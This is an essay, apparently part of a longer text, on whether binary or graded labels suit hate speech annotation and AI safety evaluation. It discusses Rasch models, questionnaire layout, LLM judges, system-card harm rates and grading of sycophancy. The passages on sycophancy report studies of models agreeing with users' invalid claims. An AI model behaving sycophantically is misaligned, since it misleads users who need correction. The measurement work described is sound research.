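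Both gains are based on very few comments. When 12 people split evenly over a comment, 45% of the possible pairs of people agree. If two of the 15 comments had changed from an even split to a unanimous answer, raw agreement would have risen by 7.3 points, which is almost the whole difference between the groups.

The rule also hides some disagreement. If one person ticks "insult" and another ticks "stereotyping", they count as agreeing, because neither answer makes the comment hate speech. Participants agreed far less on how comments expressed a negative attitude, the most detailed part of the scheme, than on the attitude itself or its target. They attributed this to inexperience in recognising such techniques. Some also admitted feeling tempted to mark a comment as negative when they disagreed with it.

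### Why narrow questions can help

A broad question leaves the annotator to decide how much each factor counts and where to set the threshold. A narrow question such as "Does this comment mention migrants?" requires almost no such judgement. When annotators disagree about a narrow question, the researcher also knows what they disagree about.

A much larger project gives mixed support to this idea. For the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, 11,143 crowd workers in the United States answered ten questions per comment on a total of 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They also ticked which kinds of group each comment was about, such as race or religion. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, report an alpha above 0.6 for every kind of group except age. Alpha was below 0.5 for the ten questions about content, and highest for the broad question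 of whether the comment was hate speech. Workers agreed less on whether it insulted, humiliated or attacked the group.

That seems to contradict the Maltese result, but the hate speech question had three possible answers and the others had five. Alpha rose when the researchers merged answers, and it rose most for the questions on inferior status, dehumanisation and violence, which they cut from five answers to two. Merging alone can account for some of that rise. Still, "Is this humiliating?" is narrower than "Is this hate speech?" but just as much a matter of opinion. Narrow questions seem to help most when annotators can find the answer in the text, as they often can when asked who is mentioned.

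### From answers to a severity score

The simplest way to combine answers is to count the yeses, but the count depends on who gave them. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, who created the corpus, used item response theory to correct for this. The theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the exam questions. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability p that an annotator says yes follows

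log(p / (1 − p)) = V − δ − α.

V is the comment's severity and α is the annotator's threshold. The papers call α the annotator's "severity". The question's difficulty, δ, reflects how severe a comment has to be before people say yes.

Most of the project's questions are not yes-or-no. Nine of the ten have five ordered answers, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For these, the model describes each step up the scale:

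log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = V − δ − α − γ_k,

where p_k is the probability of answer k and γ_k is the extra difficulty of moving from the answer below it to answer k. But workers did not use all the points consistently. In the merged version that Sachdeva and colleagues describe, five of the ten questions have only two answers left, so half of this "graded" instrument ended up as yes-or-no questions.

Kennedy and colleagues estimated difficulties from −2.62 for negative sentiment to 3.11 for calls for genocide. Consider a comment with a severity of 1.5, about the score of a real one that compared an ethnic group to cockroaches. If five of the questions are treated as plain yes-or-no questions, the model gives these chances of a yes:

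| Question | Difficulty | Annotator with α = 0 | Annotator with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferior status | −0.51 | 88% | 73% |
| Dehumanisation | 0.61 | 71% | 47% |
| Hate speech | 0.86 | 65% | 41% |
| Violence | 2.22 | 33% | 15% |
| Genocide | 3.11 | 17% | 7% |

On average, the first annotator says yes 2.7 times and the second 1.8 times. A plain count would make the comment look milder whenever the second annotator rated it, but the model adjusts the score to account for that person's lower expected number of yeses.

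The workers' thresholds have to be estimated from the same data. A worker who keeps answering no may have a high threshold or may have received mild comments. To distinguish these cases, Kennedy and colleagues gave each worker six comments from a small reference set that hundreds of others also labelled, and 20 comments that each went to four workers. The shared comments linked all the workers, much as shared items link groups in pairwise comparisons.

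The difficulties were in roughly the expected order, with violence and genocide at the top. The researchers report a reliability of 0.94 for the comment scores, after excluding almost a third of the workers for careless or suspicious answers. The scale was designed to separate eight levels of speech, but hostile comments scored about the same on average as dehumanising ones, and calls for violence about the same as calls for genocide.

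The reliability estimate may also be too high. The model assumes that a worker's answers about a comment are independent once the comment's severity and the worker's threshold are known. But a worker who finds a comment vile may let that judgment influence all ten answers. Answers on violence and genocide had a correlation of 0.93, so the second question added little to the first. Kennedy and colleagues mention a model that allows for this dependence and would estimate reliability more accurately.

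The researchers also tested how well the hate speech question alone could replace the full score. Workers' agreement on that question explained 36% of the variation in the score, and the researchers conclude that a binary question is inadequate. But the test favored the full score, which used ten answers from each worker instead of one. A fairer test would put the single question to as many extra people as the saved time allowed.

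Researchers also disagree about how to interpret α. Kennedy and colleagues call it bias and remove it from the scores, while Sachdeva and colleagues call it the annotator's perspective and suggest training classifiers that can predict how a lenient or a strict person would label a comment. Both interpretations give each person a single number, which implies that the person is equally lenient or strict with every comment. But Sachdeva and colleagues cite an analysis which found that workers more readily saw elements of hate speech in comments about groups they belonged to. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) therefore fitted a separate Rasch model for each of eight social groups, which gave every participant eight estimates.

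The same equation can place AI judges on the human scale. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer the ten questions, and all nine chose hateful answers more readily than the median human. The models were especially quick to call a comment hate speech, but generally slow to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide, apparently because they took those questions more literally.

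The models also agreed closely on the violence question, with an alpha of 0.76, even though its five-answer scale worked badly. The estimated steps between the answers were out of order, which in a Rasch model means that at least one middle answer is never the most likely choice, however severe the comment. Reducing such a question to yes or no may lose very little information.

### The same questions on different screens

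The layout of a set of binary questions affects the answers. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 crowd workers to five layouts for labelling 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. All five layouts used the same definitions and examples, and each tweet got three annotations per layout.

| Layout | Labels of "offensive" | Labels of "hate speech" |
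|---|---|---|
| A: one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E: offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Workers using layout D found a quarter more hate speech than those using layout A. With layout A's single screen, workers may have ticked one box and moved on, or treated the two categories as alternatives because they saw them side by side. Listing the hate speech box first could also have had an effect. The 1.4-point difference in hate speech between B and C is less convincing. Kern and colleagues report a t statistic of 5.93, but a simple calculation with about 9,000 labels per layout gives roughly 2, and repeated judgements by the same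 workers would usually lower it further.

The result is a reason for caution about checklists, such as the seven tick boxes in the Maltese scheme, because an unticked box can mean "no" or "I stopped looking". A separate yes-or-no question forces an answer. Wording can also affect responses. Kern and colleagues cite survey research in which people answered differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements.

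The majority labels from any two layouts agreed with an alpha of only 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech and 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language. Three new workers using the same layout would also have disagreed with the first three to some extent. No layout was repeated with new workers, so it is unclear how much of the mismatch comes from the layout.

The effects on trained models are now mostly of historical interest. The researchers trained a separate BERT model on each layout's labels and tested each model on tweets labelled under all five layouts. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes, ranged from 0.77 to 0.80 for offensive language (layout A was lowest) and from 0.68 to 0.70 for hate speech. Models did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others.

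Layout affects some large language models when they do the labelling, a question Kern and colleagues had left open. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the ten questions, so that genocide came first, four of their nine models became significantly less likely to choose hateful answers. Those models' odds of moving up to the next, more hateful answer fell by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. They were the four least capable of the nine.

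### Checklists for language models

Researchers who evaluate language models now often judge an answer on several separate criteria. For *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test based on Brazilian university entrance exams, two people checked models' answers against 200 yes-or-no criteria and agreed on 94.5%, with a kappa of 0.82. An AI judge reached kappas of 0.69 and 0.64 with the two people, and its most common error was to mark a criterion as met when they had marked it as unmet. Exam criteria are a favourable case because someone has already decided what a correct answer contains.

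Agreement drops when a criterion needs more interpretation. In *MiraMind* (2025), two people assessed 100 examples of AI reasoning about mental health on four criteria, and their raw agreement ranged from 83% to 92%. Judging whether each reasoning step was necessary produced more borderline cases, because the two people sometimes disagreed about whether a step was useful.

*AuthTrace* (2026) tests how AI systems answer questions about one author's writings. A person and an AI judge scored 200 answers from 0 to 3, and they differed mainly over whether a partly correct answer deserved a 1 or a 2. When their scores were reduced to correct or incorrect, they matched 82% of the time. Agreement was higher for yes-or-no judgements about individual pieces of evidence, at 91% on one measure and 88% on another. But for these judgements, the person only marked whether the AI judge's verdict was right,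 and it is easier to accept a verdict than to reach the same one independently.

Annotators sometimes treat a scale as a yes-or-no question. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), annotators rated AI-written research questions from 1 to 5 on effort, evidence and grounding, and most ratings were a 1 or a 5. Once a criterion is specific enough, a scale may add little information to a yes-or-no answer.

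Even when criteria are narrow, raters still have to judge how much is enough for a yes. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three AI judges received identical prompts and criteria, but their average kappa was 0.118. One model marked nearly every answer as meeting two of the criteria, while the other two were generally stricter. Better instructions can improve agreement, at least among people. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), researchers revised their instructions over several pilots, and the share of answers on which all three annotators agreed about correctness, a yes-or-no question, rose from 61% to 75%. Agreement on comparisons rose almost as much, from 63% to 75%, so the gain was not limited to binary questions.

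Disagreement on individual criteria may also matter less once the criteria are combined. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used four judgements, such as whether an answer was correct and complete, to decide which of two legal answers was better. When the procedure was repeated with different AI judges, the preference stayed the same for 91.7% of pairs and reversed for only 1.2%, although the judges had differed on individual criteria. However, AI judges can make the same mistakes, so a stable preference may still be wrong.

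### What the questions leave out

A checklist records only the harms its designer thought of. Under the Maltese rule, the wheelchair comment is negative and aimed at a member of a minority, but it contains no threat or clear suggestion, so it does not count as hate speech. That may suit a legal definition of incitement but would be a poor result for a study of ableism. Assimakopoulos and colleagues considered letting annotators add their own categories but decided against it because the additions would be hard to group. A final broad question, such as "Is this comment harmful in some other way?", would at least show how often the checklist misses a harm.

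Harm can also go unrecorded when questions depend on earlier answers. In the Berkeley project, workers who saw no reference to a group skipped most of the remaining questions, so someone who missed a coded insult recorded almost nothing about it. Kennedy and colleagues reduced this risk by underlining slurs from a list of known ones and explaining them when workers moved the mouse over them, but this helps only with slurs on the list.

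The designer also decides how much each answer counts, even with a statistical model. In a Rasch model, comments with the same total from the same annotators get the same score, whichever questions the points came from. With the merged answers, moving from "neutral" to "strongly negative" sentiment adds two points, while a yes on genocide adds one. Most calls for genocide also get points on other questions, but a politely worded one gets fewer. Other item response models estimate a separate weight for each question. Kennedy and colleagues rejected them because the questions' order of difficulty could then change from one comment to another, and the scale would lose its fixed meaning.

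Finally, ten questions take much longer to answer than one. The median worker in the Berkeley project took 49 minutes to annotate 26 comments and answer questions about their own background, or nearly two minutes per comment. Six of the 26 comments came from the reference set, so collecting four annotations for each of 1,000 new comments would take 200 workers a total of about 163 hours and cost $1,400 in pay. Collecting four yes-or-no votes per comment, at 12 seconds each, would take about 13 hours. The time saved would allow many more annotators to answer a single question, but that question would be broad, and their votes would not show which part of it they disagreed about.

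## When is a binary label enough for evaluating an AI system?

Whether one broad yes-or-no question is enough depends on the decision the answers will inform. A company may release a model only if fewer than 5% of its responses to a set of test prompts are harmful. An outside tester may want to know whether a new version fails less often than the old one. Both need a count of failures, which binary labels provide. Answers to ten narrower questions might explain the failures, but they aren't needed for either decision.

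Suppose annotators label 50 of a system's 1,000 responses harmful. The failure rate is 5%, and its standard error is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) = 0.0069,

or about 0.7 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 3.6% to 6.4%. That is precise enough to rule out a rate of 10%, but it doesn't show that the system meets a limit of 5%.

The formula assumes that the responses are independent and the labels correct. Testers often collect several responses to the same prompt, and these are not independent. For example, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues generated four responses to each of about 9,000 prompts (*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, 2025). If the 1,000 responses came from only 250 prompts, and a prompt that caused one failure always caused four, the standard error would double to 1.4 points.

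Wrong labels distort the measured failure rate most when failures are rare. If 50 of 1,000 responses are failures, and annotators catch all 50 but also flag 2% of the harmless responses, they will report 69 failures, or 6.9% instead of 5%. Collecting more responses would narrow the confidence interval but leave it centered near 6.9%.

### What equal failure rates can hide

Suppose two systems each fail 50 times in 1,000 responses, and a severe failure counts five times as much as a mild one.

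| | Mild failures | Severe failures | Failure rate | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 48 | 2 | 5% | 58 |
| System B | 30 | 20 | 5% | 130 |

The weight of five is a value judgement, because no set of labels can show that a threat is five times as bad as a condescending remark. Using a plain failure rate is also a value judgement, since it gives every failure a weight of 1. In this example the exact weight hardly matters, because any weight above 1 makes system B worse. But if B had failed only 40 times, with 25 mild and 15 severe failures, it would be better than A on the plain failure rate and at any weight below about 1.8, and worse at higher weights.

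The rate of severe failures is also harder to estimate because they are rarer. If 2 of 1,000 responses are severe failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.7%. If none are, it could still be as high as 0.3%. Someone who cares only about severe failures can still use a binary label, by asking "Is this response severely harmful?", but will need to label many more responses.

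### Can many yes-or-no votes recover severity?

If enough people vote on each response, the share who say yes can reveal something about severity. When everyone perceives the same severity V and only the thresholds vary, the earlier formula for the expected vote share shrinks to

Φ((V − T) / t),

where T is the mean and t the standard deviation of normally distributed thresholds. A researcher can reverse the formula and estimate severity as T + t × Φ⁻¹(vote share), which places an item at so many standard deviations above or below the average threshold. Unlike a score from comparisons, this one has a meaningful zero.

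| Severity, in standard deviations above the average threshold | Expected share of yes votes | Chance that all of 3 annotators say yes | Chance that all of 100 say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% | almost 0 |
| 1 | 84% | 60% | almost 0 |
| 2 | 98% | 93% | 10% |
| 3 | 99.87% | 99.6% | 87% |
| 4 | 99.997% | 99.99% | 99.7% |

Binary votes give precise estimates for items near the average threshold. With 100 votes, the standard error is about 0.13 standard deviations for an item at 0 and 0.28 for an item at 2. But items at 3 and 4 will usually both get 100 yes votes, which makes them impossible to tell apart. A researcher would need about 2,200 annotators to have a 95% chance of getting at least one no vote for the item at 3.

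Three votes per item give very little information about which of two items is more harmful. If one item lies at 1 and another at 2, three votes on each will put them in the right order 38% of the time, tie them 58% of the time and reverse them 4% of the time. Taking the majority vote removes most of the remaining information, because it would label the first item harmful 93% of the time and the second 99.8% of the time.

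Using the share of yes votes to measure severity also depends on annotators having different thresholds for harm. If training reduces the spread of those thresholds to a quarter of its former size, nearly everyone will say yes to an item that 84% of annotators previously called harmful. The binary labels become more consistent, but the vote share no longer distinguishes that item from much worse ones. Asking one automated grader the same question 100 times has a similar drawback, because it applies much the same threshold each time.

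All this assumes a normal distribution, which few projects could check. Under the weaker assumptions that Mishra and colleagues make, vote shares can be used to rank items but not to measure how far apart they are. In practice, a team that has three votes per response and wants to know about severity has to ask annotators about it directly.

### What developers measure

AI developers mostly report binary results in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's safety tests. The main measure in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is "not_unsafe", the share of responses that language models judge to contain nothing the company's policy disallows. After an update to ChatGPT's default model, this share rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% on conversations about emotional reliance on the chatbot.

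OpenAI points out that the test consists of cases its existing models had handled poorly, so these failure rates don't reflect ordinary use. That selection also favors the newer version, because a model that failed just as often as the old one, but on different prompts, would seem to have improved. The gains here are so large that selection probably doesn't explain all of them, but it could explain a gain of a few points.

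OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again uses a binary primary measure, the "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its words. The company applies stricter thresholds for users under 18 on topics such as eating disorders and emotional reliance, so a response can be safe for an adult and unsafe for a teenager. If both policies concern the same kind of harm, a single graded score could serve both, with a different cut-off for each. With binary labels, someone has to judge the response separately under each policy.

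Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a "harmless response rate", the share of prompts for which the response did not facilitate the requested harm. Without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation, the rate was 94.67% for that model and 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from requests about illegal substances. In one case the model refused to name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades this test strictly, and it flagged many responses for practical detail even though they discouraged drug use. The rate alone doesn't distinguish these responses from full cooperation.

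With the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat service, the order reversed and Fable 5.1 scored higher than Opus 5, at 99.53% against 98.54%. A business building its own product on the model and a person using the chat service would therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same kind of label. Anthropic still used the measure three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. That model's rate was again slightly below Opus 5's, mainly because of its results on illegal substances.

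Anthropic measures the share of longer conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. One bad reply fails the whole conversation, so the chance of failing rises with length. A model with an independent 1% chance of failing on each reply would fail about 10% of conversations with ten replies. The criteria differ by topic, and the company warns against comparing scores across topics. In its new test on influence operations, partial help towards a harmful goal also counts as harmful.

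Anthropic's policy experts read the conversations that the numbers summarize, and their comments include information about severity. In one test about influence operations, the model helped with ordinary campaign messages but declined to produce the posting schedule and account histories that would have disguised the accounts as independent voices. The results occasionally include a middle category too. On election integrity, for example, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 gave fewer "failed and borderline responses" than its predecessor.

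### Binary first, then severity

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI used both binary and graded labels to compare two ways of training a model to be safe. The older method teaches the model when to refuse a request, while the newer one, "safe completion", teaches it to help as far as it can without giving harmful detail. A language model first labeled each response safe or unsafe, and had to choose one even in borderline cases. It then graded the harm in the unsafe responses as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was.

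The binary labels and severity grades sometimes led to different conclusions. On openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, the model trained on safe completions failed slightly more often than an otherwise similar model trained to refuse. But Yuan and colleagues concluded from the severity grades that the additional failures were probably milder, which the binary labels alone could not have shown.

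On prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of the unsafe responses from OpenAI's older o3 model were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking also had fewer unsafe responses, so the number of moderately or highly harmful ones fell too. The shares alone wouldn't show this, because the severe share can fall when milder failures increase. If a system had 100 failures and a new version had 200, with 20 severe ones in each case, the severe share would fall from 20% to 10%. The two models differ in much besides their safety training, so the improvement may have other causes.

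The researchers also had three to five people judge each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts and rate each response as unsafe, borderline unsafe, borderline safe or safe. When the researchers merged the four ratings into safe and unsafe, 15% of o3's responses were unsafe, compared with 10% of GPT-5 Thinking's, a reduction of a third. The share with the worst rating fell by half. The binary result therefore correctly showed that GPT-5 Thinking was safer but understated the drop in the most clearly unsafe responses.

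Training needed finer safety labels than testing did. The reward for a response was its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A response with a helpfulness of 0.8 and a safety of 0.5 received a reward of 0.4. With a binary safety label, it would have received either 0.8 or 0, and the reward would not have favored a minor violation over a serious one.

### Preferences between two responses

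The same reviewers also chose which of the two responses was more helpful and which better balanced being helpful with avoiding harm. They preferred the safe-completion models on both. The preference about balance does not measure harmlessness, because a reviewer may choose a slightly riskier response that is much more useful. Like any comparison, it also cannot show whether the preferred response was acceptable. It suits a choice between two versions that have already passed a safety test.

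People's preferences also depend on who they are and how researchers ask them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user when the situation calls for correction or resistance. They used a language model to grade responses in existing collections of human preferences. When users had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, tended to prefer the more agreeable response, which won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. In Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries that aims to capture diverse values, the more agreeable response lost 2.3 points more often than it won. The two collections had different examples as well as different people, but neither set of preferences could safely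 replace asking whether a response is sycophantic.

### Three annotators with different thresholds

Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked their automated grader by having three of the paper's authors read 299 prompts and responses and label each response yes or no for inappropriate agreement. Cohen's kappa between pairs of these annotators ranged from 0.81 to 0.94. The researchers calculated it after the three had discussed their conflicting cases and revised their labels, so it does not show how well people would agree independently.

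On the 297 responses that all three annotators labelled yes or no, 55 of the 56 remaining disagreements between pairs fit a single order from the strictest annotator to the most lenient. The first annotator said yes 137 times and the second 110 times, and they disagreed 27 times, so the first said yes and the second said no in every one of those disagreements. The first and third annotators disagreed nine times, and the first said yes each time. Meg and Owen's labels in Krippendorff's example had no such order.

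The three annotators therefore seem to share an idea of sycophancy and to differ almost entirely in their thresholds for labeling it. Their discussions may have removed the misreadings and left only this difference. The difference still has a large effect on the failure rate, which is 46.5% by the first annotator's labels and 36.8% by the second's, even though their kappa of 0.81 would meet the usual standard for reliable data.

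The automated grader was stricter than any of the human annotators and flagged 51.8% of the responses. It agreed with the human majority on 275 of 299 responses and flagged the other 24, which the majority considered acceptable. Those 24 were 14% of all the responses that the majority considered acceptable. With the same false-alarm rate, the grader would report a failure rate of about 19% for a system whose true rate was 5%.

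Such a grader can still be useful for comparing two conditions. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a matching profile of the user just before the user's message, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points. This rise is smaller than the gap between the strictest and most lenient annotators, but the same grader judged both sets of responses. False alarms that were equally common in both conditions would have shrunk the measured difference by about a seventh rather than created it. However, the grader could see the conversation, so the profile may have influenced its errors.

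The researchers paired the yes-or-no flag with a score from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly endorses the claim). The score measures agreement, not harm, since a 6 is a good response when the user is right. It therefore could not replace the flag, but it can distinguish between two responses that both pass. In an experiment on training a small model, instructions that rewarded values such as empathy raised the flag rate by 2.95 percentage points and the average score by 0.17, compared with instructions that played those values down. Either measure alone would have supported the same conclusion.

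### Harmful stereotypes in stories

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) started with graded answers and then converted them to binary labels. They had 23 language models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, and the researchers looked for other attributes that appeared at least twice as often as usual. This produced 1,580 associations, including one between Jewish characters and financial professions.

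The researchers recruited 247 people in the United Kingdom, each of whom rated 50 associations. For each association, they rated how strongly they agreed that it reinforces a harmful stereotype, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". About eight people rated each association, and the researchers counted it as harmful if the median rating was 4 or more. By this measure, every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for the best model to 45 for the worst.

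Two classes suit the researchers' main question of whether harmful stereotypes are widespread. A looser cut-off could only add to the counts. The order of the models is less certain, because a model's rank may depend on how many of its associations have a median just above or below 4. The ratings are public, so anyone can move the cut-off and check. However, the ratings cannot be converted into severity scores, because the scale measures how strongly people agree that a stereotype is harmful, and someone can strongly agree that a stereotype does a little harm.

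Le Jeune and colleagues chose a panel from a single country because they feared that people from different cultures would give opposing ratings and dilute the result. Almost 90% of the panel was White. The researchers describe their counts as conservative lower bounds, since British raters may not recognise stereotypes that are harmful elsewhere. That is plausible, but "lower bound" is too strong because a different panel might also reject some of the associations that this one called harmful.

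The 23 models rated the same associations, and their average ratings correlated with people's at 0.62. They rated stereotypes about religion, immigration status and education as less harmful than people did, and those about gender as more harmful. They also chose the top score about a third as often as people did. Applying the cut-off of 4 to the models' ratings instead of people's could change both how many associations count as harmful and the mix of topics among them. The numbers on a scale can affect automated judges' ratings too, which is another reason to set the cut-off separately for each kind of judge.

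### Conditions for using a binary label

An evaluator can check in advance whether a binary label will be enough. Several people who didn't write the criterion use a written version of it to label the same responses, and the evaluator compares the failure rates they find as well as their kappa. If the rates differ by ten percentage points, as in the sycophancy study, the criterion is too loose for a release limit of 5%.

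Written instructions don't guarantee that annotators will agree. In *Something Just Like TRuST*, by Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), six students went through three rounds of training before they labelled texts as toxic or not. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.56, which corresponds to raw agreement of about 78%. Nearly half of the texts were toxic, so a rare class can't explain the low alpha. The definition of toxicity covered hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment, and applying a single label to such different things leaves a lot to the annotator's judgment.

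For a binary label to be enough, borderline cases should be too few to affect the decision. Suppose 1,000 responses include 20 clear failures and 15 borderline ones. The failure rate is 2% if annotators pass the borderline responses and 3.5% if they fail them. The system passes either way if the limit is 5%, but with a limit of 3% the result depends on the borderline responses. To check whether borderline cases matter, the evaluator can let annotators answer "borderline" for a sample of responses, then calculate the failure rate with those responses counted as passes and again with them counted as failures.

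The failures should also be similarly harmful. To check this, the people responsible for the decision can sort 50 of each system's failures into mild and severe, and agree on the lowest and highest weight they would accept for a severe failure relative to a mild one. If the same system does better at both weights, severity grades wouldn't change the choice.

A majority vote makes sense when missing a harmful response is about as bad as raising a false alarm. An evaluator who worries more about missed harm can fail a response if even one annotator says yes, which requires no new labels. In the sycophancy study, 131 responses failed by majority vote. If one yes had been enough, 139 would have failed, and if all three annotators had to say yes, only 109 would have.

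A binary label is a poor choice if someone has to rank the failures. A team that can fix only 10 of 50 failures this month needs to know which are worst. A training method that penalizes serious violations more than minor ones also requires labels that record severity.

Annotators also need a way to record that they can't judge a response without more context. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offered a "cannot decide" option, which annotators used for only two of 897 labels, so it hardly affected the results. But if annotators marked 50 of 1,000 responses as harmful and another 40 as impossible to judge, the failure rate could be anywhere from 5% to 9%. Counting the 40 as harmless, as the AUTALIC researchers did with sentences that needed more context, would hide that uncertainty. If many responses fall into this group, annotators need to see more of the conversation rather than use a finer scale.

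### A pilot with two schemes

The most direct test is to label the same sample under two schemes and see whether the decision changes. The evaluator writes down the decision rule first, for example "choose the system with fewer failures" for binary labels and "choose the system with the lower weighted total" for graded scores. The evaluator also has to fix the weights at this stage, or people may pick weights that favour the system they already prefer.

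The sample needs enough failures. At a failure rate of 5%, 200 random responses would contain only about ten failures. If systems A and B already have rough binary labels for 1,000 responses each, the evaluator can take, from each system, all 50 flagged responses and a random 100 of the 950 that passed. The evaluator then gives each of those 100 responses a weight of 9.5 in the analysis, because together they represent all 950.

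Next, the evaluator randomly assigns annotators to two groups and gives both the same written criterion. One group answers yes or no, and the other gives a score from 0 to 4 on a scale that describes each point.

If the two schemes rank the systems differently, the likely reason is either that the systems differ in the severity of their harms or that the two groups of annotators drew the line between harmless and harmful in different places. The evaluator can tell which by binarising the graded scores. Suppose the yes-or-no group finds the systems equal, while the graded scores clearly favour A. If the binarised scores are also equal, the difference comes from severity, as in the example with 58 and 130 points. If they still favour A, the two groups probably drew the line in different places, and the criterion needs revising before anyone chooses a scheme.

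The schemes can also lead to different decisions by chance. To estimate how often, the evaluator can repeatedly split the yes-or-no group into random halves and apply the rule to each half. If the two halves often choose different systems, a disagreement between the schemes is only weak evidence of a real difference between them, and the pilot needs more annotators or more responses.

When severity affects the decision, annotators may only need to score the failures. Suppose a yes or no takes 12 seconds, a score takes 24, and three people judge each of the 2,000 responses. Scoring every response would take 40 hours of annotator time. Giving every response a binary label and then scoring the 100 failures would take 22 hours. The faster procedure misses severe failures that annotators wrongly pass, so it is worth scoring a random sample of the passed responses as well.
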